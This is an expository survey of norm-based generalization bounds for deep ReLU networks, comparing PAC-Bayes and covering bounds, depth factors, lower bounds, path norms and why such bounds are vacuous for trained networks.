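A change of $\gamma/4$ in each score moves a margin by at most $\gamma/2$. This leaves enough room to turn the guarantee for noisy networks into one for the trained network itself. (The noise level has to be fixed before seeing the data, so the proof works through a grid of possible values of $s$.) With this $\sigma$ in the divergence $\|w\|^2/(2\sigma^2)$, the complexity term comes out, up to logarithms, as

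$$\frac{B}{\gamma\sqrt n}\Big(\prod_{i=1}^L s_i\Big)\,L\sqrt h\,\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^L\frac{\|A_i\|_F^2}{s_i^2}}.$$

Each ratio in the sum is at least 1, so the last square root is at least $\sqrt L$. Together with the $L$ in front, this again gives a factor of at least $L^{3/2}$. The $L$ appears because the effects of the noise in the $L$ layers add up, and the $\sqrt h$ appears because a wide matrix of random noise has a large spectral norm.

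### Which of the two is better?

The first version of the covering bound used the sum of the absolute values of all the weights in a layer. This sum is large when most weights are nonzero, so the covering bound was larger than the PAC-Bayes bound for dense matrices and smaller for extremely sparse ones. Bartlett and colleagues then replaced the sum with the sum of the rows' Euclidean lengths, which can be smaller by a factor of up to $\sqrt h$ for width $h$, or 10 at width 100.

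That settled the comparison. The sum of row lengths is at most $\sqrt h$ times the Frobenius norm, and

$$\Big(\sum_{i=1}^L r_i^{2/3}\Big)^{3/2}\le L\Big(\sum_{i=1}^L r_i^2\Big)^{1/2},$$

so the PAC-Bayes bound follows from the covering bound and, up to logarithms, never improves on it. Neyshabur and colleagues acknowledge this in the later version of their paper. The two agree when all rows have the same length and all layers are alike. If a layer of width 100 has all its weight in one row, the covering bound's term for that layer is ten times smaller.

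The PAC-Bayes proof is easier to modify, however, because one can change the noise without redoing the rest. Yi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds*, identify two weaknesses in the proof. It adds equally strong noise to every weight, although trained networks are far more sensitive to some weights than to others, and it uses a loose estimate of the noise's spectral norm. They instead choose the noise based on a matrix that describes how sensitive the outputs are to each disturbance of the weights. Some choices of this matrix recover earlier PAC-Bayes bounds, and others give tighter ones.

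### What the new bounds gained

The explicit factor $L^{3/2}$ equals $2^{L-1}$ at four layers and is smaller from five layers on. For wide networks the change of norm matters more. The table uses a stack of identity matrices of width 100, with zero reference matrices, and leaves out constants, logarithms and the common factor $B/(\gamma\sqrt n)$. The last two columns include the norms.

| Layers | $2^{L-1}$ | $L^{3/2}$ | 2015 formula, identity matrices | 2017 covering formula, identity matrices |
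|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2.8 | 200 | 280 |
| 5 | 16 | 11 | 1.6 million | 1,100 |
| 10 | 512 | 32 | 5.1 trillion | 3,200 |
| 20 | 524,288 | 89 | $5\times10^{25}$ | 8,900 |

Each identity matrix has Frobenius norm 10, and the 2015 formula multiplies these norms together. In the 2017 formula, the width enters through the correction factor, which sums contributions from the layers and so contains $h$ only once. The 2017 bound is much smaller than the 2015 bound, but a parameter-counting bound of order $Lh$ gives only 1,000 for ten layers and 2,000 for twenty.

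Neyshabur and colleagues worked out when their bound improves on parameter counting, in the favourable case where $B$ times the product of spectral norms is about as large as $\gamma$. If the layers are similar, the ratio of Frobenius to spectral norm must be well below $\sqrt{h/L}$. For ten layers of width 100, this threshold is about 3.2, while the ratio can range from 1 to 10 and is 10 for the identity. The weights must therefore act mainly along a few directions, which unstructured random matrices do not.

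### What stayed

With zero reference matrices, every ratio $b_i/s_i$ is at least 1. Golowich and colleagues point out that the covering bound can then never fall below

$$\frac B\gamma\Big(\prod_{i=1}^L s_i\Big)\sqrt{\frac{L^3}{n}},$$

up to logarithms. Even if $B/\gamma$ times the product stays constant, this becomes trivial once $L$ is of order $n^{1/3}$. For 50,000 examples that is about 37 layers, before counting constants and logarithms. The PAC-Bayes bound contains an extra $\sqrt h$ and becomes trivial when $L$ reaches the order of $(n/h)^{1/3}$, which at width 100 is about 8. At least some of this growth comes from the proof, since the covering bound also has a factor of $L^{3/2}$ for the thin networks from the previous section, whose complexity does not depend on depth.

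Later work has lowered the exponent 3/2 in some settings. For transformers, the architecture of today's language models, *Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers* (2026) replaces a depth dependence of $C^LL^{3/2}$, where $C$ is a per-layer factor, with $\sqrt L$ when only the spectral norms are limited.

The product of spectral norms is the more serious problem, because it can still grow exponentially with depth. Neyshabur and colleagues note that spectral norms close to 1 avoid this, but neither theorem guarantees that training produces such norms. *Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2026) describes this family of bounds as "perpetuating the exponential reliance on depth". A better proof cannot remove the product for networks constrained only by their spectral norms, because Bartlett and colleagues give a lower bound that contains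 it.

Spectral norms alone are not enough for a bound independent of network size, so a second measure of the weights is needed, but it can be limited to one layer. *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* (2023) proves such a bound using only the Frobenius norm of the first layer and the spectral norms of the others, although the bound depends exponentially on those spectral norms.

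### Does spectral complexity track generalization?

Bartlett and colleagues also tested whether their measure behaves like the generalization gap. They trained a version of AlexNet without any normalization or regularization, using plain stochastic gradient descent with step size 0.01. They trained mainly on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour images in ten classes, using either the real labels or random ones.

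Unlike the Euclidean norm of the weights, the product of spectral norms closely followed the gap between test and training error. Bartlett and colleagues mark gaps of 0.3 and 0.9 in their plot, and 0.9 is the expected gap when a network memorizes random labels. The product kept growing after the gap levelled off, but dividing it by the margin removed that growth. The curves show only relative changes, because the plot rescales the products so that the two curves for random labels meet.

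A second set of plots shows how the margins of individual training images are distributed. The raw margins look similar for real and random labels. After division by the spectral complexity and the size of the data, the margins are clearly smaller for random labels, as expected if these normalized margins reflect how hard the task is. MNIST's handwritten digits, on which many methods reach about 1% test error, have much larger normalized margins than CIFAR-10. By this measure, CIFAR-100, which has the same kind of images in 100 classes, looks about as hard as CIFAR-10 with random labels, and random images look harder still.

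The normalized margins stabilized over 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 passes through the data, even though the weights kept growing. Weight decay at strengths of $10^{-6}$, $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-4}$ made no visible difference. In a smaller test, random noise changed the predicted label in 5.86% of cases for the 100 images with the lowest margins and in 0.04% of cases for images with high margins.

These results are good evidence that the ratio of norms to margins reflects the difficulty of a task, which no bound based on architecture alone can do. The experiments could not have revealed a wrong exponent on depth, because all the networks had essentially the same architecture and $L^{3/2}$ was therefore constant. They also provide little evidence about the rest of the correction factor. The plots use the sum of absolute weights from the first version of the paper, and Bartlett and colleagues report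 that switching to row lengths or Frobenius norms made a negligible difference.

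## Can the depth factor be removed, and what do lower bounds forbid?

The 2017 bounds reduced the explicit depth factor to $L^{3/2}$ by using spectral norms. Golowich and colleagues returned to Frobenius norms and peeling, and obtained a factor of about $\sqrt L$ with a small change to the 2015 proof. Under further assumptions, they removed the factor entirely. All these bounds still contain the norm product, and lower bounds show that this is unavoidable for any bound that uses only the norms of the separate layers.

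### Peeling inside an exponential

The 2015 proof gains a factor of 2 at each ReLU because it bounds the larger of two random sums by their sum. This bound is loose, since both usually lie close to the same average and the larger is only slightly above it. The same step loses much less when applied to exponentials. The exponential of the larger sum is at most the sum of the two exponentials, and after taking logarithms a doubling only adds $\ln 2$.

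Let $S$ be the largest value of $\sum_i\epsilon_if(x_i)$ over the class, so that $n\,\mathrm{Rad}(F_L)$ is the average of $S$. Jensen's inequality gives, for any $\lambda>0$,

$$n\,\mathrm{Rad}(F_L)=\mathbb E\,S\;\le\;\frac1\lambda\ln\mathbb E\,e^{\lambda S}.$$

Golowich and colleagues peel the layers off inside the exponential, with the same steps as before. If $M$ is the product of the Frobenius norms, this leaves

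$$n\,\mathrm{Rad}(F_L)\;\le\;\frac1\lambda\ln\Big(2^L\;\mathbb E\exp\Big(\lambda M\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^n\epsilon_ix_i\Big\|\Big)\Big).$$

The factors of 2 have accumulated inside the logarithm, where they contribute $L\ln2/\lambda$. What remains is the random length $Z=M\|\sum_i\epsilon_ix_i\|$. Its average is at most $MB\sqrt n$, as for a linear predictor. Flipping one sign changes it by at most $2MB$, so a standard concentration inequality limits the contribution of its fluctuations to $\lambda M^2B^2n/2$. Altogether,

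$$n\,\mathrm{Rad}(F_L)\;\le\;MB\sqrt n+\frac{L\ln2}{\lambda}+\frac{\lambda M^2B^2n}{2}.$$

A small $\lambda$ makes the second term large, and a large $\lambda$ the third. The best choice makes them equal, at $\lambda=\sqrt{2L\ln2}/(MB\sqrt n)$, and the bound becomes

$$\mathrm{Rad}(F_L)\;\le\;\frac{MB}{\sqrt n}\Big(1+\sqrt{2L\ln2}\Big).$$

On average, the largest of $2^L$ Gaussian variables also exceeds their mean by at most $\sqrt{2L\ln2}$ standard deviations. The proof still allows for $2^L$ cases, but it now uses the fact that they all stay close to the average.

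The factor in brackets is 4.7 for ten layers and 6.3 for twenty, compared with 512 and 524,288 in the 2015 theorem. If $M=B=\gamma=1$, about 9,000 examples reduce the complexity term of a ten-layer network to 0.1, compared with 105 million under the 2015 theorem.

A function that grows faster than the exponential would have an inverse that shrinks $2^L$ further, but Golowich and colleagues point out that it is difficult to control the average of such a function applied to the random length. Even $e^{z^2}$, which grows about as fast as sums with random signs allow, would only give $\sqrt L$ again.

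### A layer that passes on a single number

The new bound grows as $\sqrt L$ even for the thin networks described earlier, in which every matrix after the first is a single number and complexity does not depend on depth. To cover this case, Golowich and colleagues showed that every deep network with a limited Frobenius norm product is nearly thin at some layer.

A linear network with diagonal matrices shows why. Suppose each matrix has Frobenius norm at most 1, so the squares of its diagonal entries add up to at most 1. The network multiplies each input coordinate by one diagonal entry per layer. Over many layers, a coordinate shrinks to nearly zero unless its entry is close to 1 in absolute value in nearly every layer. The other entries in those layers must then be close to 0, so those matrices are close to rank 1.

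In general, let $\Gamma$ be a lower limit on the product of the spectral norms. The ratio of Frobenius to spectral norm is at least 1 in every layer, and it equals 1 only for matrices of rank 1. Multiplied over all layers, the ratios come to at most $M/\Gamma$, so at least one of the first $r$ layers has a ratio of at most $(M/\Gamma)^{1/r}$. Replacing this layer's matrix with its best rank-1 approximation changes the output by at most

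$$B\Big(\prod_{i=1}^Ls_i\Big)\sqrt{(M/\Gamma)^{2/r}-1},$$

where $s_i$ is again the spectral norm of layer $i$. If $M/\Gamma=100$, the square root is 0.31 for $r=100$ and 0.10 for $r=1{,}000$. The approximation improves slowly.

A rank-1 matrix reduces its input vector to one number and multiplies a fixed vector by it. The layers above it, however many there are, therefore compute a function of a single number, whose Lipschitz constant is at most the product of those layers' spectral norms. Such functions can be covered by functions that go up one step, go down one step or stay level between neighbouring points of a grid. At grid spacing $u$, the logarithm of the number of covering functions grows only as $1/u$, whereas the covering bound for a single layer grew as $1/u^2$. The complexity of the whole network is thus close to that of its first $r$ layers or fewer.

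These lower layers contribute about $\sqrt{r/n}$ to the bound, and the error of the replacement contributes about $\sqrt{\ln(M/\Gamma)/r}$. The two balance when $r$ is near $\sqrt n$, and both are then of order $n^{-1/4}$. Leaving out constants and logarithms of $n$, the result for a loss with slope at most $1/\gamma$ is

$$\frac{MB}{\gamma}\;\min\left\{\frac{\sqrt{\ln(M/\Gamma)}}{n^{1/4}},\;\sqrt{\frac Ln}\right\}.$$

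The first expression does not contain $L$, but it shrinks more slowly as $n$ grows. Halving $n^{-1/4}$ takes 16 times as many examples, compared with four times as many for $\sqrt{L/n}$. It is also larger than $\sqrt{L/n}$ unless the network has more than about $\sqrt n$ layers, or 224 for 50,000 examples. Including the theorem's logarithms of $n$ raises this threshold to about 8,000 layers, before constants. The theorem shows that limits on norms can make a bound independent of depth and width, but it doesn't improve the guarantee for networks of ordinary depth.

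The same method makes the covering bound of Bartlett and colleagues depth-free if the Frobenius norms are also limited. The rate then slows to $n^{-1/8}$, so halving the bound requires 256 times as many examples.

### Keeping the faster rate

Sellke (2023), in *On Size-Independent Sample Complexity of ReLU Networks*, kept the rate $1/\sqrt n$ and showed that the factor $\sqrt L$ often disappears anyway. Let $R_k$ be the product of the first $k$ layers' spectral norm limits divided by the product of their Frobenius norm limits, with $R_0=1$. Then

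$$\mathrm{Rad}(F_L)\;\le\;\frac{15\,MB}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{\sum_{k=0}^{L-1}R_k}.$$

No term in the sum exceeds 1, so the sum is at most $L$ and the bound is never worse than the earlier one, apart from the constant. If every matrix's Frobenius norm is twice its spectral norm, each term is half the one before and the sum stays below 2 at any depth.

The proof peels the layers in blocks. After each block, the remaining random quantity belongs to a shallower network, and the spectral norms limit that network's outputs. This quantity therefore fluctuates less than the Frobenius norms alone would imply. This permits a larger $\lambda$ for the next block, which reduces the $\ln2/\lambda$ that each doubling adds.

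For a stack of identity matrices of width 100, the sum is at most 1.11, but because of the constant, the bound is smaller than that of Golowich and colleagues only beyond about 160 layers. A more general version in the same paper, which treats every layer as its own block, lowers that threshold to about 15 layers.

Thin networks are the worst case for this refinement, although depth has no effect on their complexity. All their matrices have rank 1, so every $R_k$ can be 1 and the factor $\sqrt L$ returns. The results leave open whether $\sqrt L$ is ever needed at the rate $1/\sqrt n$. The unresolved cases are networks whose early layers are nearly, but not exactly, rank 1.

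### The norm product is still there

None of these improvements reduces $M$. For the stack of ten identity matrices of width 100, with an added output layer that selects one coordinate, $M$ is still $10^{10}$. With $B=\gamma=1$ and 50,000 examples, the $\sqrt L$ bound then has a complexity term of about 440 million.

For this network the covering bound of 2017 is far smaller than the peeling bound, despite its factor of $L^{3/2}$. More generally, suppose the ratio of Frobenius to spectral norm is $\rho$ in every layer. Apart from constants, logarithms and the spectral norms, the peeling bound is $\rho^L\sqrt L$ and the covering bound with zero reference matrices is at least $\rho L^{3/2}$. The peeling bound is sure to be smaller if $\rho^{L-1}<L$, which means a ratio below 1.29 for ten layers and 1.17 for twenty. Its smaller explicit factor of $\sqrt L$ therefore helps mainly when each matrix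 acts almost entirely along one direction.

### What the lower bounds forbid

Bartlett and colleagues proved that the spectral norm product can't be avoided either. For ReLU networks with one output, at least two units in every other layer, and a spectral norm product of at most $r$, they give a lower bound that, for inputs of length $B$, amounts to

$$\mathrm{Rad}(F)\;\ge\;c\,\frac{rB}{\sqrt n}$$

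for some constant $c$. Their proof reduces the problem to linear predictors. One way to do this is to let two units compute $w\cdot x$ and $-w\cdot x$. The ReLUs keep the positive part of each, identity matrices pass both numbers upwards, and the output layer subtracts one from the other, which recovers $w\cdot x$. The first and last matrices have spectral norms $\sqrt2\,\|w\|$ and $\sqrt2$, so the product is $2\|w\|$ at any depth. The class therefore contains all linear predictors with weight norm up to $r/2$, and it is at least as good at fitting noise as they are.

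The product of the norms cannot in general be replaced with the norm of the multiplied matrices, which can be much smaller. Bartlett and colleagues note that a network's matrices can multiply to zero while the network computes a nonzero function. For example, if the first layer maps a number $x$ to $(x,-x)$ and the second adds its two inputs, the matrices multiply to zero, but with a ReLU in between the network computes $|x|$.

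Golowich and colleagues extended the lower bound to all Schatten $p$-norms with $p\ge1$, which apply the $p$-norm to the list of a matrix's singular values. The Frobenius norm is the case $p=2$, and the spectral norm is the limit $p=\infty$. If layer $i$ has norm at most $M_i$, the complexity after applying a suitable loss can be at least of order

$$\frac{B}{\gamma\sqrt n}\Big(\prod_{i=1}^LM_i\Big)\,h^{\max(0,\;1/2-1/p)}.$$

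For Frobenius norms, the factor that depends on $h$ drops out, and the lower bound differs from the upper bound only by a factor of $\sqrt L$. For spectral norms, a factor of $\sqrt h$ remains, which is 10 at width 100, so limiting the spectral norms alone cannot give a bound that is independent of width.

The proof obtains the $\sqrt h$ by using $h$ groups of examples, each along its own coordinate axis. A diagonal first layer with entries $\pm1$ has spectral norm 1 whatever its size, so it can fit the random signs of each group separately. Each group contributes about $\sqrt{n/h}$, for a total of about $\sqrt{nh}$, compared with $\sqrt n$ when all examples lie along a single direction. A Frobenius norm limit would instead bound the sum of the squared entries across all groups.

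One weakness of the construction, which Golowich and colleagues acknowledge, is that after the first layer it takes the largest coordinate of the whole vector, which an ordinary ReLU layer does not do. Later work covers ordinary ReLU layers in shallow networks. *Towards Understanding the Role of Over-Parametrization in Generalization of Neural Networks* (2018) proves a lower bound for ReLU networks that exceeds their Lipschitz constant by a factor of order $\sqrt h$, a result that does not hold for linear networks. *The Sample Complexity of One-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, 2022) confirms that limiting the hidden layer's Frobenius norm is enough for a width-independent guarantee, while limiting its spectral norm in general is not. The paper also shows that limiting the spectral norm is enough for certain convolutional networks and for sufficiently smooth activation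 functions, and that the result for smooth activations extends to deeper networks.

One bound uses only spectral norms and has no explicit depth factor, but it weakens severely as the number of input coordinates $d$ grows. It treats the network as an arbitrary Lipschitz function, and Golowich and colleagues note that the complexity of such functions shrinks only as $n^{-1/d}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples. A small colour image from CIFAR-10 has 3,072 coordinates, so halving the bound would take $2^{3072}$ times as many examples.

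Sellke cites the lower bound of Golowich and colleagues as showing that polynomial dependence on depth is unavoidable with spectral norms. However, the explicit factor in that bound depends on width, and $L$ enters only through the norm product. The lower bound of Bartlett and colleagues has no explicit depth factor either. They regret that it contains only the spectral norm product and not the rest of their upper bound, so it doesn't show whether any of the $L^{3/2}$ in the upper bound is necessary.

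The same kind of gap exists when one limits the absolute weights entering each unit. Exponential peeling works here too, and Maiale, Trofimova and De Marinis (2025), in *Approximation bounds for norm constrained deep neural networks*, put the resulting upper bound next to a lower bound for ReLU networks. If $K$ limits the product over the layers of the largest such sum, and no input coordinate exceeds $B$ in absolute value, the upper bound is

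$$\frac{BK}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{2(L+\ln d)}.$$

The lower bound is $Ks/(2\sqrt2\,\sqrt n)$, where $s$ is the root-mean-square size of the largest input coordinate. It again comes from linear functions inside the class. With 3,072 coordinates and $s=B$, the upper bound is about 17 times the lower bound for ten layers and about 30 times for fifty.

All these lower bounds concern whole classes of networks, showing that some network within the norm limits can fit noise well, not that a particular trained network generalizes badly. The stack of identity matrices belongs to the same class as networks that compute linear functions with very large weights, so a bound that depends only on the product of Frobenius norms gives both the same value, which is far too high for the identity stack. A bound that uses more information about the trained weights or the data can distinguish the two without contradicting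 any of the lower bounds.

### Counting paths instead of multiplying norms

The path norm measures all the layers together by multiplying the absolute values of the weights along each route through the network and summing the products over all routes. For the first layer, it uses the size of each unit's incoming weights in place of individual weights. Multiplying one ReLU layer by a positive factor and dividing the next by the same factor leaves the path norm unchanged. In the identity stack that ends by reading off one coordinate, only one route has all nonzero weights, so the path norm is 1, while the Frobenius norm product is $10^{10}$.

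The advantage depends on the zeros in the weight matrices. Some $100 \times 100$ orthogonal matrices have only $\pm0.1$ as entries. Their spectral norm is 1, but the absolute values in each row add up to 10, so ten such layers multiply the path norm by $10^{10}$.

Nakhleh and Nowak (2026), in *Deep Neural Variation Spaces*, studied the class of all functions that networks of any width can compute or approximate with a path norm of at most 1. For ReLU networks, they obtain

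$$\mathrm{Rad}(F_L)\;\le\;2C\sqrt{\frac{L\ln2+\ln(d+1)}{n}},$$

where $C$ depends on the size of the inputs and the limits on the first layer. The proof is again a version of peeling inside an exponential. With 3,072 input coordinates, going from ten to fifty layers raises the bound by 69%.

The bound grows faster with depth for some other activation functions, because the theorem multiplies it by the activation's Lipschitz constant once per hidden layer. That constant is about 1.13 for the GELU, a smoothed ReLU, so fifty layers multiply the bound by several hundred. This growth is exponential in depth, although Nakhleh and Nowak describe such a base as very small.

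For functions of one variable, they prove that depth hardly matters. On the interval from $-1$ to 1, a two-layer ReLU network with path norm at most 2 can compute or approximate any function in the class, whatever the depth $L$. The complexity of the deep class is therefore at most twice that of the two-layer class.

Their proof uses a quantity that a ReLU cannot increase. It is the sum of all the changes of slope inside the interval, plus a term at each end that depends on the function's value and slope there. For $f(x)=x$ the end terms are 1 each and the slope never changes, so the total is 2. After a ReLU the function is flat up to 0 and then rises. The new kink adds 1, but the term at the flat end drops to 0, so the total is still 2. Every function in the first layer has a total of at most 2, and the weighted sums that later layers form cannot raise that limit.

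This seems to conflict with a well-known argument for depth. Applying a triangle function to its own output $L$ times gives a sawtooth with $2^L-1$ kinks. A deep network can produce this sawtooth with three units per layer, while a two-layer network needs exponentially many units. Nakhleh and Nowak show that the sawtooth has a path norm of at least $2^L(2^L-1)$ in a network of any depth, which is about a million for $L=10$. The triangle has slopes of $\pm2$, so each additional application doubles the slopes. If the triangle is shrunk until its path norm is within the limit of 1, repeating it adds no teeth and only makes the function smaller. The exponential growth in this example comes from rescaling between layers, which a norm product also measures, and not from repeated use of the ReLU.

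In several dimensions the result for one variable still applies along every straight line, so no function in the class can oscillate quickly in any direction. But a third layer does enlarge the class, since a pyramid-shaped function of two or more variables can lie in the three-layer class although its two-layer norm is infinite. Nakhleh and Nowak write that it is unknown which other functions the third layer adds, and whether further layers add any. Their lower bounds on covering numbers come from two-layer networks and do not grow with depth, so it remains open whether the upper bound's mild growth with depth is necessary.

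## Why were these bounds vacuous for trained networks?

A bound that contains a product of the layers' norms stays small in a deep network only if those norms are close to 1, and trained networks have larger ones. *Deterministic PAC-Bayesian Generalization Bounds for Deep Networks via Generalizing Noise-Resilience* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) reports spectral norms of 2 or 3 and Frobenius norms near $\sqrt h$. The table uses these values to compute the norm product divided by $\sqrt n$, leaving out every other factor in the bound.

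| Norm of each layer | Product, 10 layers | Examples needed for a bound below 1 | Product, 50 layers | Examples needed for a bound below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (spectral) | 1,024 | 1 million | $10^{15}$ | $10^{30}$ |
| 3 (spectral) | 59,049 | 3.5 billion | $7\times10^{23}$ | $5\times10^{47}$ |
| $\sqrt{1000}$ (Frobenius, width 1,000) | $10^{15}$ | $10^{30}$ | $10^{75}$ | $10^{150}$ |

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so even the mildest case in the table needs twenty times as many. Leaving out the ratio $B/\gamma$ is realistic for some networks. In Nagarajan and Kolter's experiments on MNIST, the inputs have length about 10 and training stops once 99% of the examples have a margin of at least 10, so the ratio is about 1.

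### Where the large norms come from

Most of the size of these norms is present before training starts. Suppose the entries of an $h$ by $h$ matrix are independent random numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt h$. The $h^2$ squared entries average about $1/h$, so they add up to about $h$, and the Frobenius norm is about $\sqrt h$. The matrix leaves the length of a typical vector nearly unchanged, but the spectral norm depends on the direction the matrix stretches most, and it is close to 2 when $h$ is large. Stochastic gradient descent moves the weights only a modest distance from their starting point at any width, so according to Nagarajan and Kolter the trained matrices roughly keep these norms.

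ReLU networks are commonly initialized with weights of standard deviation $\sqrt{2/h}$, which compensates for the signal that the ReLUs remove. Each weight matrix then has a spectral norm of about 2.8. Ten such layers leave the length of a typical input roughly unchanged, but the product of their spectral norms is about 33,000.

### Why the product overstates sensitivity

The product of spectral norms equals the largest possible stretch only if each layer sends its most-stretched direction into the most-stretched direction of the next. Take the matrices

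$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{and}\quad\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrices diag(2, 1/2) and diag(1/2, 2) each have spectral norm 2, but their product is the identity. A ten-layer ReLU network that alternates between them has a norm product of 1,024 but a Lipschitz constant of 1.

Trained networks are somewhere in between. Nagarajan and Kolter trained a network of depth 11 and width 1,280 on 4,096 MNIST images and measured the length of each layer's output. Multiplying the input length by a spectral norm of about 2 per layer gives an upper bound of about 10,000 at the tenth layer, at least 100 times the lengths they observed. In narrower networks of varying depth, the term containing the norm product grew by a factor of 2.15 per layer. Nagarajan and Kolter's own bound uses quantities that describe how the layers act together on the training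 data, and most of these grew by a factor of only about 1.57 per layer. That growth is still exponential, so misalignment explains much of the excess but not all.

### The extra loss for convolutional layers

A convolutional layer applies one small kernel of weights at every position of an image, so its operator matrix contains a copy of the kernel for each position, or 1,024 copies for a CIFAR-10 image of 32 by 32 pixels. A kernel that averages a 3 by 3 patch has nine weights of 1/9 and a Euclidean length of 1/3. If we ignore the edges of the image, its operator matrix has a Frobenius norm of $32/3$, or about 11, and its row lengths add up to $1024/3$, or about 341. The matrix's spectral norm is only 1, because averaging cannot lengthen the signal.

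Ten of these layers have only 90 weights in total, but the product of their Frobenius norms is about 19 billion, and the correction factor in the covering bound of Bartlett and colleagues, with zero reference matrices, is about 11,000. Both bounds cover matrices whose rows can vary independently, whereas training changes all copies of a kernel together. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018) had the same problem in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach* when they tried to describe a trained network with fewer numbers, because compressing each copy of a kernel separately makes the number of new parameters proportional to the number of pixels.

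### Published values

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, were among the first to compute these bounds from trained weights. They found that the best Rademacher bounds then available for ReLU networks were vacuous for networks trained by stochastic gradient descent. Bounds based on the number of parameters were also vacuous on MNIST, even for a network with only 72 units in a fully connected first layer, because that layer alone has about 56,000 weights.

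Arora and colleagues evaluated several bounds on VGG-19, a 19-layer convolutional network, after training it on CIFAR-10 to 100% training accuracy and 92.45% validation accuracy. The smallest of the earlier norm-based bounds, from Bartlett and colleagues, was about $10^{15}$, far above the VC dimension. This figure is roughly a number of examples rather than an error rate. For 50,000 training images, it gives a complexity term of about 140,000, while the measured gap between training and validation accuracy is under 0.08. Arora and colleagues also left out depth and logarithmic factors, which would have made the figure larger.

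Later assessments are similar. *PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Xiao, Sun and Luo, 2023) reports norm-based bounds above $10^9$ for VGG networks on CIFAR-10 and calls finding smaller ones an open problem. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes most existing norm-based bounds as vacuous. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) adds that some cannot be evaluated because they contain unknown constants.

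A measure can be far too large to give a useful bound and still be higher for networks that generalize worse. In *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, Neyshabur and colleagues trained a VGG network on subsets of CIFAR-10 with either true or random labels. They compared four norm measures divided by the margin, leaving out factors that depend only on depth or width. All four were higher for random labels, and the difference grew with the number of training examples. This would be reassuring if the bounds for true labels also shrank as the training set grew, as the test error does.

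### Bounds that grow with the training set

Nagarajan and Kolter, in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019), tested how these bounds change with the number of training examples $n$. They trained fully connected networks of depth 5 and width 1,024 on MNIST subsets of different sizes, updating the weights after every example and stopping at the same margin each time. The test error fell as $n^{-0.43}$. However, the distance of the weights from their initial values grew at least as fast as $n^{0.4}$, and the product of spectral norms grew about as fast as $n$. Because this product grew faster than the $\sqrt n$ in the denominator of the two spectral-norm bounds of 2017, the bounds grew with $n$ too, at least as fast as $n^{0.68}$.

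The fitted rates imply the following changes when the training set becomes 16 times larger:

| Network and training | Bounds multiplied by | Test error multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Depth 5, one example per update | 6.6 | 0.30 |
| 32 examples per update | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| One hidden layer of 50,000 units | 0.83 | 0.38 |

Shallower networks did better in this respect, which fits the form of the bounds. If every layer's spectral norm grows as $n^a$, the product grows as $n^{La}$, so slow growth in each layer becomes fast growth in a deep network. In the experiments, the first layer's norm grew most. But depth is only part of the explanation, since the bounds barely shrank even with a single hidden layer.

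The choice of margin doesn't explain the growth either. Nagarajan and Kolter repeated the calculation with the median margin, which already incurs a margin loss of 0.5, and the bounds still grew as $n^{0.48}$, whereas a parameter-counting bound, despite its faults, always shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$. Batch size matters more than the choice of margin. With the training set fixed at 16,384 examples, smaller batches gave a slightly lower test error but raised the bounds by about two orders of magnitude.

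### An example where uniform convergence fails

Nagarajan and Kolter blame uniform convergence, the proof method behind almost every bound so far, which bounds the generalization gap for all functions in a class at once. They constructed a linear classifier that generalizes well, but for which any uniform convergence bound that limits the gap in both directions is nearly vacuous.

Each input has a few signal coordinates, which reveal its label $y=\pm1$, and a much larger number $D$ of noise coordinates. The noise is Gaussian with variance $32/D$ per coordinate, so its squared length is about 32. The weights start at zero, and the algorithm takes one gradient step for each training example. These steps store the signal in the weights, but they also add each example's noise vector, multiplied by its label.

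On a new input, the signal contributes 4 to the product of the label and the score. The stored noise contributes almost nothing, because independent random vectors in a very high dimension are nearly perpendicular. The classifier therefore gets nearly all new inputs right. On a training input, the stored copy of its own noise adds about 32, for a total of about 36. If we reverse the noise in every training input but keep the signal and the labels, the total becomes about $4-32=-28$, so the classifier gets every altered example wrong.

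Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the altered training set is exactly as probable as the original. A uniform bound may fail on a small fraction of training sets, but it must hold on all the others for every classifier at once. Nagarajan and Kolter show that whichever small fraction is excluded, some training set and its altered version both remain. The classifier trained on the first has an expected error of at most a small $\varepsilon$ but an error of 1 on the second, so the bound must be at least $1-\varepsilon$. This holds even if the class contains only classifiers that the algorithm produces, all with low expected error, so a sharper choice of norm can't help.

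Nagarajan and Kolter found the same behaviour in a two-layer ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to distinguish points on two spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. Its test error fell as $n^{-0.5}$. Moving each training point to the other sphere and switching its label produced an equally probable dataset that the network got completely wrong. Neither example is deep, so a bound with a better dependence on $L$ would fail on them too. They conjecture that deep networks behave similarly, with a simple overall decision boundary and many tiny distortions around the training points. They leave open whether uniform convergence works when training includes explicit regularization such as weight decay.

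### Replies

Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their argument applies only to bounds that limit the gap between training error and expected error in both directions. A guarantee for new data only has to rule out an expected error far above the training error, but in their example the error is high on the altered training set and low on new data. Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020), in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*, call this "not a particularly concerning failure mode". However, existing proofs bound the gap in both directions, and Nagarajan and Kolter know of no easy way to make them one-sided.

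Zhou and colleagues confirmed the failure in linear regression with noisy labels. They studied the smallest-norm predictor that fits every label exactly, whose expected squared error approaches the noise variance $\sigma^2$, the best possible value. Even a two-sided bound tailored to the algorithm cannot go below $3\sigma^2$. They then required the bound to hold only for predictors with zero error on the given training set. This excludes the pairs in which a predictor does badly on the altered data, and the resulting bound gives the correct limit of $\sigma^2$. A low norm and a perfect fit are together enough to obtain this limit, but neither is enough alone.

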